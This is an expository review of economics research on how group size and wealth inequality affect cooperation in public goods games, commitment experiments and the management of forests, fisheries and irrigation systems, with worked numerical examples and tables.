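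The students played 21 games each, in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and saw how many others were cooperating but not which ones. Each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. Across all the payoffs that Martínez-Martínez and Normann tried, players cooperated 57% of the time in pairs, and the rate fell steadily as groups grew, to 13% in groups of nine.

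Groups of two and three also learned to cooperate. Their cooperation rates were 29 and 45 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven. Groups of four or more did not improve, and they lost almost all their cooperation in the first minute of a game. Their members rarely all cooperated at once, even briefly. Martínez-Martínez and Normann note that market experiments show a similar break between three firms and four.

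### Strategic uncertainty

Cooperation fell in larger groups even though the basic incentive to maintain it was the same at every size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about whether others will cooperate even when everyone would benefit from doing so.

Suppose a player is choosing between defecting throughout and cooperating until somebody defects. In the basic game, cooperating in the first round costs 4 whatever the others do. It earns an extra 4 in every later round, but only if all the others also started by cooperating. If each of them does so with probability *p*, and there are *N* players, the chance that all of them do is *p*ᴺ⁻¹. With a discount factor of δ, the later rounds are together worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as one round today. Cooperating is therefore the better bet if

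*p*ᴺ⁻¹ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

The table shows how much patience this requires if each of the others is as likely to cooperate as not.

| Players | Chance that all the others cooperate | Discount factor needed if they certainly will | Discount factor needed given the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
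| 9 | 1 in 256 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

The theory correctly predicts that cooperation falls with group size, but it predicts the amount of cooperation less well. The chance that a game would continue for another tenth of a second was about 0.998, higher than every figure in the table. If players could react that quickly, cooperating would be the better bet even in groups of nine. But people react more slowly. If they take one second, the relevant discount factor is about 0.98, which is too low for nine players. If they take three seconds, it is about 0.95, which is too low for six. Even at these speeds, pairs should have found cooperation easy, but they cooperated only a little more than half the time.

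The calculation also assumes that one defection ends all cooperation, but tolerating a defector can also be sensible. If eight people in a group of nine cooperate and one defects, the eight still earn 13 each, compared with 10 if they all stop cooperating. Even so, few of the larger groups managed to keep cooperating with a defector among them.

When a lone defector earned 22 instead of 18, players cooperated less and group size had no statistically clear effect, perhaps because cooperation had less room to fall. In separate sessions, players could use a slider to cooperate partially. They cooperated much less than before, even though the slider could have helped them build trust gradually. Each extra member lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in these sessions, compared with nearly 5 when players had to either cooperate fully or defect.

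Boczoń and colleagues (2025) independently ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas with 2, 4 and 10 players. Their payoffs were less forgiving, because a player benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, the study found a similar effect of strategic uncertainty and showed that letting players communicate could overcome it. This would be expected if doubt about the others is what makes cooperation difficult, because communication can raise *p* without changing the payoffs.

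### Agreeing to be bound

Players might also remove the doubt by committing to cooperate. Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 12 could do this. Their 308 students played 20 rounds in fixed, anonymous groups, and each student received 10 points per round. Every point contributed produced 2.4 points for the group, whatever its size, so the MPCR was 0.6 in groups of 4, 0.3 in groups of 8 and 0.2 in groups of 12.

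At the start of each round, players said whether they were willing to commit all their points. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to go ahead. If all voted yes, the commitment became binding on them and each paid a fee of 1 point, but a single no vote cancelled it. Players who had not volunteered could give whatever they liked.

A commitment is profitable for its members if at least half the group joins, at any of the three sizes. For example, if six out of 12 players commit, each member gets 0.2 × 60 − 1 = 11 points, more than the 10 they would have if nobody gave anything. An outsider who gives nothing gets 22. Players who cared only about their own points should therefore have formed these half-size coalitions equally often at every size.

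Groups of four formed a binding commitment in 39% of rounds, groups of eight in 15% and groups of 12 in 11%. Average contributions fell from 6.0 points in groups of four to 3.2 in groups of eight and 2.4 in groups of 12. When a commitment took effect, contributions were about 9 points at every size. The larger groups contributed less mainly because they agreed less often, but they also gave less when agreement failed: 2.2 points in groups of eight and 1.6 in groups of 12, compared with 3.7 in groups of four.

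Detemple and Kosfeld traced the failures to two causes. Everybody volunteered in 37% of attempts in groups of four, 12% in groups of eight and 2% in groups of 12. More often, the larger groups had a coalition of at least three quarters of the members, but somebody in it voted no. Such coalitions succeeded 44% of the time in groups of four, 11% in groups of eight and 13% in groups of 12.

About a fifth of players always voted against these incomplete coalitions, probably because they disliked paying while outsiders free-rode. They nearly always voted yes when everybody had volunteered. One such player was enough to block an agreement, and although they were about equally common at every group size, the share of groups with at least one rose from 42% in the smallest groups to 77% and 90% in the larger ones. Their refusals might still have helped by persuading outsiders to join, but after a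 failed vote, an outsider volunteered in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four and only 28% of the time in the larger groups.

This is strong evidence that unanimity becomes a problem as groups grow, even while they are still small. It is weaker evidence about groups that can decide by majority or whose members can talk, since these players could do neither. Detemple and Kosfeld point out that majority rule is not always available, because it requires the authority to bind those who lose the vote. They contrast the Paris climate agreement, which relies on voluntary targets, with the European emissions trading system, which can rely on majority voting in existing institutions.

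### Taking from a commons, and playing with strangers

In all these games, players decide whether to help one another, and nobody uses up a shared stock. In experiments on extraction, the number of users also changes how much a selfish person would take. Suppose people set traps in a lake, and each trap earns 120 minus the total number of traps. A single owner would do best with 60 traps, which earn 3,600. If each user sets the number that is best for them given what the others do, two users set 40 each and earn 3,200 in total. Four set 24 each and earn 2,304, and nine set 12 each and earn 1,296. A group of nine may therefore overfish more than a pair even if its members are just as willing to cooperate. To test for a difference in cooperation, one would have to compare each group with what selfish players would do in a group of that size. Nosenzo and colleagues report that researchers have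 done this with firms choosing how much to sell, which has the same structure. Pairs sold less than predicted, while larger groups tended to sell more.

Experiments with anonymous strangers remove several advantages that small groups might have. Players do not have to face each other afterwards, and they are as anonymous in a group of four as in a group of 40. They usually cannot expel a cheat or choose whom to work with. In a second study, with 1,132 people, Wu and colleagues let some players punish others or choose partners by reputation. These players cooperated more than those who could do neither, in groups of 4, 20 and 40. But the experimenters supplied the information players needed. In a real group, somebody has to notice who is cheating, and this may be easier when there are fewer people to watch.

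Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, mapped friendships in 134 villages in Honduras, then had 2,591 villagers play ten rounds of a public goods game in anonymous groups of five. Players soon settled into giving a lot or giving little, and seldom changed afterwards. Those with more friends in the village gave more and were more likely to keep giving, while household wealth did not reliably predict contributions. Every group had five members, so the study did not test whether group size matters. The results do suggest that existing friendships affect cooperation even when people can't see who is giving, an influence that experiments with randomly assigned groups of strangers leave out.

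## Is there a best number of users for a forest or an irrigation system?

Unlike players in a laboratory game, people who share a forest or a canal have to patrol the forest or clear the canal, or pay someone else to do it. A larger group has more labour and money for this, but also more people who may free-ride and who have to agree. If the extra labour and money matter most to small groups, while free-riding and disagreement do most harm in large ones, medium-sized groups will do best.

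Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a village needs a forest guard who costs 450 a year, and each household that pays gives 20. In a village of 10 households, 90% pay. Each extra household lowers that share by one percentage point, because people find it harder to keep track of who has paid.

| Households | Share who pay | Money collected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 180 |
| 30 | 70% | 420 |
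| 50 | 50% | 500 |
| 70 | 30% | 420 |
| 90 | 10% | 180 |

Only villages with 35 to 65 households can afford the guard. If the guard cost 200, any village with 12 to 88 households could. The workable range of sizes therefore depends on local costs, and a village may not need to be near the peak of the curve to look after its forest.

### Paying for a guard

Since 1931, the law has let villagers in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalayas, elect councils to manage local forests. Most councils need either money for a guard or volunteers to do the guard's work. In *Group Size and Successful Collective Action*, Agrawal compared five councils whose villages had similar amounts of forest per person.

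| Village | Households | Council founded | Meetings a year | Annual budget (rupees) | Budget per household (rupees) | Wood per hectare (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokhri | 10 | 1989 | 2 | 300 | 30 | 179 |
| Tangnua | 21 | 1988 | 4 | 500 | 24 | 166 |
| Kana | 25 | 1991 | 4 | 670 | 27 | 116 and 149 (two areas) |
| Kotuli | 50 | 1962 | 8 | 1,750 | 35 | 301 |
| Bhagartola | 70 | 1939 | 12 | 3,800 | 54 | 205 |

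The two larger councils kept lists of rule-breakers and the fines they owed. The three smaller ones recorded no offences, but their members told Agrawal that they struggled to monitor the forest.

Agrawal's explanation is that poor households can spare only a little, and a small village cannot hire a fraction of a guard. Economists call this kind of cost lumpy. Larger villages also had an advantage against outsiders. Only 11 of the roughly 25 villages in the area had councils, and people from the other villages took wood illegally from their neighbours' forests or used government forests. A village that caught them might need to win over officials or go to court, which took money and time.

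The two larger councils were also decades older. Agrawal doubted that this explained their success, because their records show regular meetings and a variety of rules from the beginning. But age could still explain some of the difference in the trees, because the larger councils had protected theirs for much longer.

None of the five villages had more than 70 households, so Agrawal could not have seen a decline among very large groups, though he expected one. Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, looked at 28 Kumaon councils and found that medium-sized villages did better at providing guards than small or large ones. They explained this with lumpy costs and imperfect exclusion, meaning that a village cannot entirely stop people who don't help protect the forest from using it. In their explanation, lumpy costs hold back small villages, while imperfect exclusion hurts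 large ones more because each household has more neighbours who could pay instead.

### Groups formed by officials

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, objected that earlier claims that collective action peaks in medium-sized groups, including Agrawal and Goyal's, relied on plotting it against group size without accounting for other differences between groups. They were able to account for such differences in China's Wolong Nature Reserve, which is home to about 4,900 people and a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas.

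In 2001, the reserve's administrators began paying households to watch for illegal logging. They divided the forest along rivers, ridges and valleys and assigned each parcel to a group of 1 to 16 households, because marking out a small parcel for every household would have been hard. Households could not choose their parcel or their partners, but each group decided how often to patrol and whether to take turns. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost some of its payment, unless the households had reported the culprit.

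Yang and colleagues asked 156 households how much time they spent on patrol, and used satellite images to measure forest cover on 151 parcels in 2001 and 2007. After adjusting for other differences, they found that households in groups of eight or nine spent the most time on patrol, at 9.2 working days a year each. Forest cover grew most in parcels with nine households, by 15.8 percentage points (from 60% to about 76%, for example).

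The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a group of five or 12 households would have done nearly as well as a group of nine. The published coefficients imply that forest cover grew by roughly 9.5 points with one household, 14 with five, 15 with 12 and 10 with 16. The coefficient that makes the curve bend is only 2.2 times its standard error, so the data don't identify the best size very precisely. Yang and colleagues also left out one parcel where tourism development had cleared land. This was reasonable, but nine households were guarding that parcel, so the exclusion removed a very poor result for the group size that came out best.

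To find out why size mattered, Yang and colleagues studied 113 households in groups of two or more. They counted a household as free-riding if it took the payment but never patrolled, and enforcement as strong if a group punished such households, for example by docking their pay or telling them off. They interpreted their results to mean that each added household raised the probability of free-riding by 15% and strengthened enforcement by 10%, while strong enforcement reduced free-riding by 52%. These percentages come from coefficients in a model of yes-or-no outcomes, so they indicate the relative strength of the effects better than the actual changes in probability.

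Both expected effects were therefore present, but free-riding was stronger. Multiplying the coefficients suggests that better enforcement offset only a little over a third of the extra free-riding that came with each new household. The model assumes each effect is the same at every group size, so it can't explain why effort rises and then falls. Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the balance between the two effects may shift as groups grow, but they did not show this.

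Officials formed the groups, so motivated households could not choose each other and exclude less willing ones, and a healthy forest could not attract more households to guard it. This removes two common reasons to distrust a comparison of small and large groups. But officials did not assign households at random. They gave larger and more distant parcels to larger groups, and paid slightly more for the distant ones. Yang and colleagues counted travel as part of a household's effort, so some of the extra effort in larger groups may have been travel.

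Yang and colleagues replied that distance and pay had straight-line relationships with effort, so they could not have produced a hump. This is a good reason to believe the curve bends, but a straight-line effect can still move the peak. If longer journeys added half a day a year to each household's effort for every extra household in its group, then without that effect the peak would be at a group size about two households smaller.

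Patrol effort is also an imperfect measure of protection. Households with a local leader in the family spent 54% less labour on patrols than others. Yang and colleagues believe people were less willing to log illegally in parcels guarded by well-connected households, so those households had less need to patrol.

### Communities that split as they grew

Wolong's administrators fixed the size of each group, but communities in the Italian Alps could divide when they became too large. Casari and Tagliapietra (2018), in *Group size in social-ecological systems*, studied 156 communities in the Trentino region that shared forests and pastures between 1249 and 1801. The region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size. Their article for Atlas of Science, *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*, gives a median community size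 of 140 people and a mean of 176.

These are estimates, because the records list only the heads of household who came to a meeting. Casari and Tagliapietra adjusted for absences using the quorum, which averaged 71%, and multiplied by 4.5 people per household. The estimate for a meeting of 28 household heads would be about 33 households and 147 people. With 3.5 or 5.5 people per household, a range they consider reasonable, it would be 114 or 180 people.

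Communities recorded more than once tended to move towards about 150 people. Of the smallest, 73% had grown or stayed the same size by the next record, compared with 34% of the largest. Some of this may be due to measurement error. If bad weather kept people away from one meeting, the community would look unusually small and would probably seem to have grown by the next one. Such errors alone could make small communities appear to grow and large ones appear to shrink, but they would not explain why the average size stayed stable while the region's population grew.

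Casari and Tagliapietra point out that 150 is also a proposed limit on how many social relationships a person can keep up. But they offer a simpler explanation too, based on the cost of running an organisation. Suppose this cost is a fixed amount *F* plus the square of the number of members *n*. Splitting the group in half means paying *F* twice, but it makes the rest of the cost smaller. It saves money if

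*F* + *n*² > 2*F* + 2(*n*/2)²,

which is true when *n* is greater than √(2*F*).

If *F* is 10,000, the cost per member is lowest at 100 members, where it is 200. At 71 or 141 members it is 212, only 6% higher, so groups of quite different sizes could do almost equally well. A group should split only once it has more than 141 members, which is well above the best size.

Meetings were a burden for some communities. The people of Arco wrote in their charter of 1480 that it would be harmful to bring everybody together repeatedly. Tagliapietra (2013), in *A threshold hypothesis of institutional change*, found that some large communities kept a single organisation and added layers within it rather than splitting.

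### Irrigation systems

A larger group of irrigators has more hands to clear the canal, but also more farmers who want water at the same time. Studies of irrigation disagree about which matters more:

- **Nepal:** Lam (1998), in *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, found no significant relationship between the number of irrigators and the condition of the canals, the delivery of water or the productivity of the farms.
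- **The Philippines:** Fujiie, Hayami and Kikuchi (2005), in *The Conditions of Collective Action for Local Commons Management*, found that farmers had more difficulty organising collective action in larger irrigation associations.
- **India:** Meinzen-Dick, Raju and Gulati (2002), in *What Affects Organization and Collective Action for Managing Resources?*, found that farmers were more likely to form an organisation where a canal served a larger area.

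These results may conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. Agrawal distinguishes between organising a group and achieving its purpose, and a large canal could make organising more worthwhile without making the purpose easier to achieve. Area is also only a rough guide to the number of farmers. As for Nepal, a statistical test for a straight-line relationship can miss a hump-shaped one, because a rise among small groups and a fall among large ones may cancel out.

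### Does one number suit every commons?

The sizes that people have managed to make work vary a great deal.

| Setting | Size | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Wolong, China | 9 households, or about 31 people | The group with the largest estimated gain in forest |
| Trentino, Italy | About 33 households, or 150 people | The size towards which communities tended |
| Kumaon, India | 50 and 70 households | The two more successful councils out of five |
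| Irrigation systems worldwide | 105 users | The median of 47 systems in a research database |

The database also includes some very large irrigation systems, which raise the mean to 312 users. Casari and Tagliapietra, who compiled the figures, think they fit the idea that social limits determine group size. But a median shows only which sizes are common among the cases researchers chose to study, not whether those groups did better than larger or smaller ones.

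The numbers in the table are also hard to compare because they count different things. Poteete and Ostrom's *In Pursuit of Comparable Concepts and Data about Collective Action* (2004) complains that such inconsistent definitions make it difficult to build on earlier research. An Alpine community could have a size of 28 counting the people at a meeting, 33 counting households, or 147 counting everybody who used the commons. Yang and colleagues counted only the households responsible for a parcel, although many other people in the reserve benefit from the forest.

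Group size is also hard to define when a group divides up its work. If 400 farmers share a canal with ten branches, and the 40 farmers on each branch choose someone to negotiate with the other branches, the group size could be 400, 40 or 10. Each farmer may need to watch only the 39 others on the same branch, and each negotiator has to agree with only nine others. A limit on how many people can cooperate face to face therefore doesn't limit the size of the whole system in the same way.

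Resources with more users are often larger, too. Hausner, Fauchald and Jernsletten (*Community-Based Management*, 2012) found that Sámi reindeer herders in Norway managed small winter pastures shared by few herding groups more sustainably than larger pastures. This could be because there were fewer groups or because a small pasture is easier to oversee. In Bolivia, *Market access and community size influence pastoral management* reports that herds from larger communities grazed longer on shared wetlands, which might mean overuse. But larger communities also had more pasture, so their land may have been able to support the extra grazing.

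Finally, groups that fail tend to disappear before anyone can study them. Casari and Tagliapietra describe the Alpine communities as well-functioning, and the 14 or so villages without a forest council in Agrawal's area had no council records to compare. If most large groups collapse early, the few that survive will be unusually well organised, and size will look less harmful than it is. Wolong largely avoids this problem because officials created the groups and Yang and colleagues analysed all but one of the mapped parcels. But those groups had outside inspectors and regular payments, so we can't tell from their results how many households could have protected the forest without that support.

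## In theory, does unequal wealth raise or lower what a group provides?

Olson's argument was about unequal stakes, not unequal wealth. If a little money moves between members and their interest in the good stays the same, then in the simplest model the group provides as much as before.

### When the distribution makes no difference

Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* that shifting income among people who all contribute to a public good does not change the total amount they provide.

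The two have 60 between them. As in the earlier example of members with 12 tokens each, satisfaction is private spending multiplied by *G*, the group's total contribution. Someone with wealth *w* who gives *g*, while the other gives *h*, therefore chooses *g* to maximise

(*w* − *g*) × (*g* + *h*).

Giving slightly more lowers a contributor's payoff by *G* per unit, because private spending falls, and raises it by *w* − *g* per unit, because the good grows. A contributor stops when the two are equal, so the amount kept, *w* − *g*, equals *G*. If both contribute, each keeps *G* and another *G* goes to the good. The total of 60 is therefore 3*G*, and *G* is 20.

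| Wealth | Gifts | Private spending | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 20 and 20 | 20 |
| 35 and 25 | 15 and 5 | 20 and 20 | 20 |
| 45 and 15 | 22.5 and 0 | 22.5 and 15 | 22.5 |
| 60 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 |

When 5 moves from one person to the other, the recipient gives 5 more and the other gives 5 less, so the total given and the amount each keeps don't change. This holds even if their tastes differ. If one of them always wants to keep twice *G*, the total is 15 whether the keener contributor starts with 25 and the other with 35, or they start with 20 and 40.

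The result fails once the poorer person has less than 20, because that person already gives nothing and cannot give less. The richer person gives half of what they have, so *G* rises with each further transfer to them. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analyzed the effects of these larger transfers in 1986.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's result in an experiment that unexpectedly moved income between group members. Total giving did not change, whether the transfer made incomes more or less equal. But individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts. The total can still match the prediction if these smaller adjustments cancel out, as when the person who gains 5 gives only 3 more and the person who loses 5 gives only 3 less.

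A larger total can leave some people worse off. When wealth is split 45 and 15, the poorer person's satisfaction is 337.5, down from 400 at equality. In a bigger group, though, everyone can gain. In the earlier example, five people who had 12 each gave 2 apiece, so their satisfaction was 10 × 10 = 100. Suppose four of them hand 3 each to the fifth, who then has 24, gives 12 and keeps 12. The four stop giving, but they keep 9 and benefit from the 12 provided, so their satisfaction is 108, and the fifth person's is 144. None of the four would hand over the 3 voluntarily, so somebody has to impose the transfer. *In praise of inequality* (De Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) proves more generally that social welfare can rise when incomes are made unequal enough that only the rich provide public goods.

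Besides a fixed set of contributors, Warr's result requires that a unit of giving add the same amount whoever gives it, which would not be true if one person owned a digger and the other a spade. People also have to care only about the total, and take no pleasure in their own gift. Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007), in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, add that inequality lowers provision if contributions complement each other, as when each farmer maintains one stretch of a dyke. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* shows that redistribution can raise or lower the total if people don't know each other's incomes, even when the same people contribute. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, Warr's result also fails if contributors take account of how their gifts affect the prices of private goods.

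### When land cannot move to its best use

The two people above could turn a unit of private spending into a unit of the public good. Farmers often can't make such a trade. A farmer with little land may have plenty of time to clear the canal, but no way to exchange that time for another field.

Bardhan and colleagues built a model around this difficulty. In it, land and water are complements, so water is worth more to a farmer who has more land. Each extra hectare on the same farm adds less to the harvest than the last, so spreading land evenly would normally produce more. The model assumes there is no good land market to move fields from large farms to small ones.

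For example, suppose two farmers have 20 hectares in total, and a farmer's crop is worth √(10 × water × √land). Each hour a farmer spends clearing the canal costs that farmer 1 and brings them 2 units of water. The table gives two versions. In the first, the neighbour gets 1 unit from that hour, perhaps because farmers mostly clear the stretch by their own fields. In the second, the neighbour gets 2, which makes the canal a pure public good. The joint gain is the value of both crops minus the cost of the work.

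| Hectares | Hours worked, neighbour gets 1 | Joint gain | Hours worked, neighbour gets 2 | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 21.1 | 42.2 | 15.8 | 47.4 |
| 14 and 6 | 20.6 | 41.3 | 18.7 | 49.0 |
| 16 and 4 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 48.3 |
| 18 and 2 | 21.2 | 38.5 | 21.2 | 45.7 |
| 20 and 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

In the first version, both farmers work as long as neither has more than 16 hectares. Inequality between them reduces total labour, because a farmer with twice as much land wants only about 1.4 times as much water. Moving from equal farms to 14 and 6 hectares makes the farmer with more land work 6.2 hours more and the other 6.7 hours less. At 16 and 4, the farmer with less land stops working. Taking more land from this farmer can't reduce their labour any further, so total labour starts to rise. But the joint gain keeps falling, because the land produces less on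 the larger farm.

In the second version, any difference in land makes the smaller farmer stop clearing the canal. The larger farmer wants more water, and clearing enough for one farm supplies both. Some inequality therefore raises the joint gain, because the only contributor works harder and the neighbour benefits in full. The joint gain peaks when the farms are about 14 and 6 hectares. If land is more unequal than that, the loss from distributing it badly outweighs the gain from a cleaner canal.

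Bardhan and colleagues proved that this pattern is more general. The joint gain is highest when wealth is equal among contributors and equal among non-contributors. Some inequality between the two groups may raise it further, and for a pure public good it always does. The proof requires that each extra hectare and each extra unit of water add less to the crop than the last in a particular way, but common production functions in economics meet this condition. If doubling both land and water doubled the crop, the distribution of wealth among contributors would not affect the joint gain, as in Warr's model.

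The prediction about who contributes reverses if private wealth can substitute for the shared good. Farmers with their own wells need the canal less than farmers without, so the poorest gain most from clearing it. In the extreme case of a pure public good and a perfect substitute, Bardhan and colleagues find that only the poorest farmer contributes, if anyone does.

In a commons, where each user takes too much, inequality lowers the total take but still leaves land badly distributed. Small departures from equality reduce the joint gain when overuse does little harm, but some inequality is better than none when overuse does a lot of harm, because it reduces the take. Bardhan and Ghatak's earlier paper, *Inequality, Market Imperfections, and Collective Action Problems*, found an inverse U for commons, with efficiency rising with inequality at first and then falling.

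### A fishery where moderate inequality does most harm

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996), in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their model of a fishery, efficiency is highest near equality and at extreme inequality, and lowest in between.

The difference arises because this model has no land to misallocate but has two seasons, and fish left after the first season multiply before the second. Suppose two fishers share a stock of 100 tonnes that grows fourfold between seasons, and their boats can together catch 400 tonnes a season. In the second season they catch everything that is left and divide it in proportion to their boats. Their combined catch is largest if they catch nothing in the first season and 400 tonnes in the second.

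If each fisher can catch 200 tonnes, each gets 200 by waiting, provided the other also waits. A fisher who does not wait can take at most the 100 tonnes already there, so neither gains by fishing early.

Now suppose one fisher has a capacity of 320 tonnes and the other 80. If both wait, the smaller fisher gets 80 tonnes. If only the smaller fisher starts immediately, that brings in 80 tonnes, the remaining 20 grow to 80, and a fifth of those adds another 16. The total is 96 tonnes, so the smaller fisher doesn't wait. The larger fisher would then get 64 tonnes by waiting but 80 by joining in, so both fish immediately and the stock is gone.

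With capacities of 340 and 60, the smaller fisher still fishes early but can take only 60 tonnes. The larger fisher leaves the other 40 tonnes to grow to 160, because waiting yields 136 of those, compared with 85 from fishing early too.

| Capacities | First season | Total catch over both seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | Both can wait | 400 |
| 300 and 100 | Both can wait, but only just | 400 |
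| 320 and 80 | Both fish | 100 |
| 340 and 60 | Only the smaller fishes | 220 |
| 380 and 20 | Only the smaller fishes | 340 |
| 400 and 0 | The only fisher waits | 400 |

In general, a fisher is willing to wait for the others only if that fisher owns at least 1/*g* of the total capacity, where *g* is the factor by which the stock grows. Here the stock grows fourfold, so the minimum share is a quarter. With *n* equal fishers, each owns 1/*n*, so the stock has to grow at least *n*-fold. Fourfold growth could therefore be enough for four equal fishers to wait, but not for five.

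In the top two rows, both fishers "can" wait, but they might not. A fisher who expects the other to fish at once gains nothing by waiting, so emptying the lake is also an equilibrium. Equality makes full conservation possible, but the fishers still face the same strategic uncertainty as players in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas. At 340 and 60, the larger fisher waits whatever the other does, so some conservation is certain, though less than two equal fishers would achieve if both waited. Because the game lasts only two seasons, neither fisher can punish the other later, as players in a longer game could.

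The fishers might avoid the outcomes in the middle of the table by dividing their boats differently. With capacities of 320 and 80, the larger fisher ends up with 80 tonnes and the smaller with 20. If the larger one gave away boats with a capacity of 20, both could wait, and they would get 300 and 100. Both would also wait if the larger fisher could confiscate anything the smaller one caught early. Giving that power only to the smaller fisher would change nothing, because the smaller one is the one who wants to fish early.

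Opportunities elsewhere make conservation harder. If both fishers could fish at once and then leave for other work worth 50, the pair with 200 each would still wait, since leaving would bring each a total of only 150. At 300 and 100, the smaller fisher would leave. But if only the larger fisher could leave, perhaps with a trawler that can work in distant waters, and leaving was worth 250, the larger fisher would go. So in this model either the richer or the poorer fisher may overfish, depending on how much each has to gain from the fishery compared with what they could earn outside it.

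### Voluntary restraint and agreed rules

Baland and Platteau (1999), in *The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local Resource Management*, separate voluntary effort, the case discussed so far, from restraint under a common rule. When effort is voluntary, they find that better-endowed users contribute more, but that inequality may help or hinder the group. When users have to accept a common rule, inequality tends to make agreement harder.

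Suppose a skilled fisher catches 70 tonnes a year from an overfished lake and a less skilled one catches 30. With restraint, the lake would yield 120. Equal quotas of 60 would double the second fisher's catch but reduce the first's by 10 tonnes, so the first has reason to refuse even though the total would rise by a fifth. Quotas of 84 and 36 would leave both better off, but the fishers would then have to agree on how skilled each of them is and monitor two limits instead of one.

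*The distributive effects of regulating common property*, published by the UN's food agency, the FAO, models a similar case with two users, one of whom gets twice as much value from a given level of use. The uniform quota that maximises their joint payoff cuts the more productive user's payoff from 0.52 to 0.32, while the other user gains. If the two are similar enough, both gain. The paper cites Johnson and Libecap's study of the Texas shrimp fishery. They argued that the more productive fishers would oppose uniform quotas because they would lose out, and that compensation could win them over but would be difficult to administer.

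In *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II* (1998), Baland and Platteau show that when only crude rules such as uniform quotas are available, greater inequality reduces the efficiency gain that regulation can achieve without making anybody worse off.

Users may even reject a rule that most of them would later support. In another example from the FAO text, 100 users earn 10 each, and a reform would remove 40 of them at random while raising the income of the rest to 20. Thirty users know they will stay. Each of the other 70 has a 30 in 70 chance of staying, so they expect to earn about 8.6 and vote against the reform. If somebody imposed it anyway, the 60 who remained would vote to keep it.

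### Models in which people learn by copying

The models above assume that people work out what is best for them. In evolutionary models, people try strategies and drop those that do badly. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) reviews earlier evolutionary work and reports mixed results. In 2008, Santos and colleagues found that cooperation spread more easily among diverse players than among identical ones, over a wide range of conditions. But in 2023, Flores and colleagues found that when players can choose how much to give, small gifts can displace large ones. More people may then contribute, but without the large contributions that would help the group most.

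Foster and colleagues asked whether it matters how players learn. In their public goods game, players have different amounts to contribute, and each gives all of it or nothing. In some versions players copy others who earn more, while in others they judge their own payoff against a target or against what they would have earned by switching.

A game with two players and a marginal per capita return of 1.5 shows the difference. If one player gives 10 and the other gives nothing, each receives 15, so the contributor gains 5 and the free-rider gains 15. A contributor who copies the more successful player will stop giving and gain nothing, but one who considers what would happen after stopping will keep giving to avoid losing the gain of 5.

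Foster and colleagues proved that under their copying rules, the average share of players who cooperate can never exceed half if free-riders always earn more than contributors, and it never did in 56,000 combinations of settings. When players instead judged their own payoff, cooperation exceeded half in 90% of the settings where the marginal per capita return was above 1, and in none where it was below 1. So the learning rule makes this difference only when players get back more than they contribute, which removes the free-rider problem.

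Unequal contributions don't overcome the limit either. Under one copying rule, the size of contributions doesn't affect how often people cooperate. Among players who compare their payoff with what they would get by switching, those with more to give cooperate more often when giving benefits them and less often when it doesn't. Everyone in the main model interacts with everyone else, so these results don't rule out an advantage for diverse populations in which people deal mainly with their neighbours.

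The table lists what each set of assumptions predicts when wealth becomes more unequal.

| Assumptions | Predicted effect of more inequality |
|---|---|
| Pure public good; wealth converts freely into gifts; the same people keep contributing | None |
| The same, but the poorer members have stopped contributing | Total provision rises |
| Shared good complements land; no land market; diminishing returns; everyone contributes | Total provision and joint gain fall |
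| The same, but land moves from non-contributors to contributors | Total provision rises; joint gain may rise or fall |
| Two-season fishery with no agreed rule | Full conservation becomes impossible, then partial conservation returns |
| Commons under a uniform quota | Agreement becomes harder |
| Players copy whoever earns more, and free-riders always earn more | Cooperation stays at or below half |

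## How do people cooperate in experiments when their means are unequal?

In one round of a linear public goods game, a selfish player gives nothing, whether they have 12 tokens or 36. If unequal endowments change what people give, the reason must be something other than self-interest, such as reciprocity or ideas about fairness. In most experiments unequal endowments reduce giving, but the effect depends on who holds the extra tokens and on the production function.

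### Rich and poor players in 24 experiments

Suchon and Théroude pooled the original data from 24 published experiments on linear public goods games with unequal endowments. The data covered 58,878 decisions by 7,650 people, in groups of three to five. People contributed an average of 58.6% of their tokens when everyone in their group started with the same amount, and 45.6% when the starting amounts were unequal.

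Most of the difference came from the rich, meaning players with more than their group's median endowment. They gave 43% of their tokens. The poor gave 55%, which was not clearly different from what people in equal groups gave. The table shows the shares that Suchon and Théroude's model predicts as inequality grows.

| Gini coefficient of endowments | Share given by the poor | Share given by the rich |
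|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.13 | 55% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% |

If two players have 36 tokens each and two have 12, the group's Gini coefficient is 0.25. At the predicted rates, each rich player gives about 15 tokens and each poor player about 6, so the rich still provide most of the public good.

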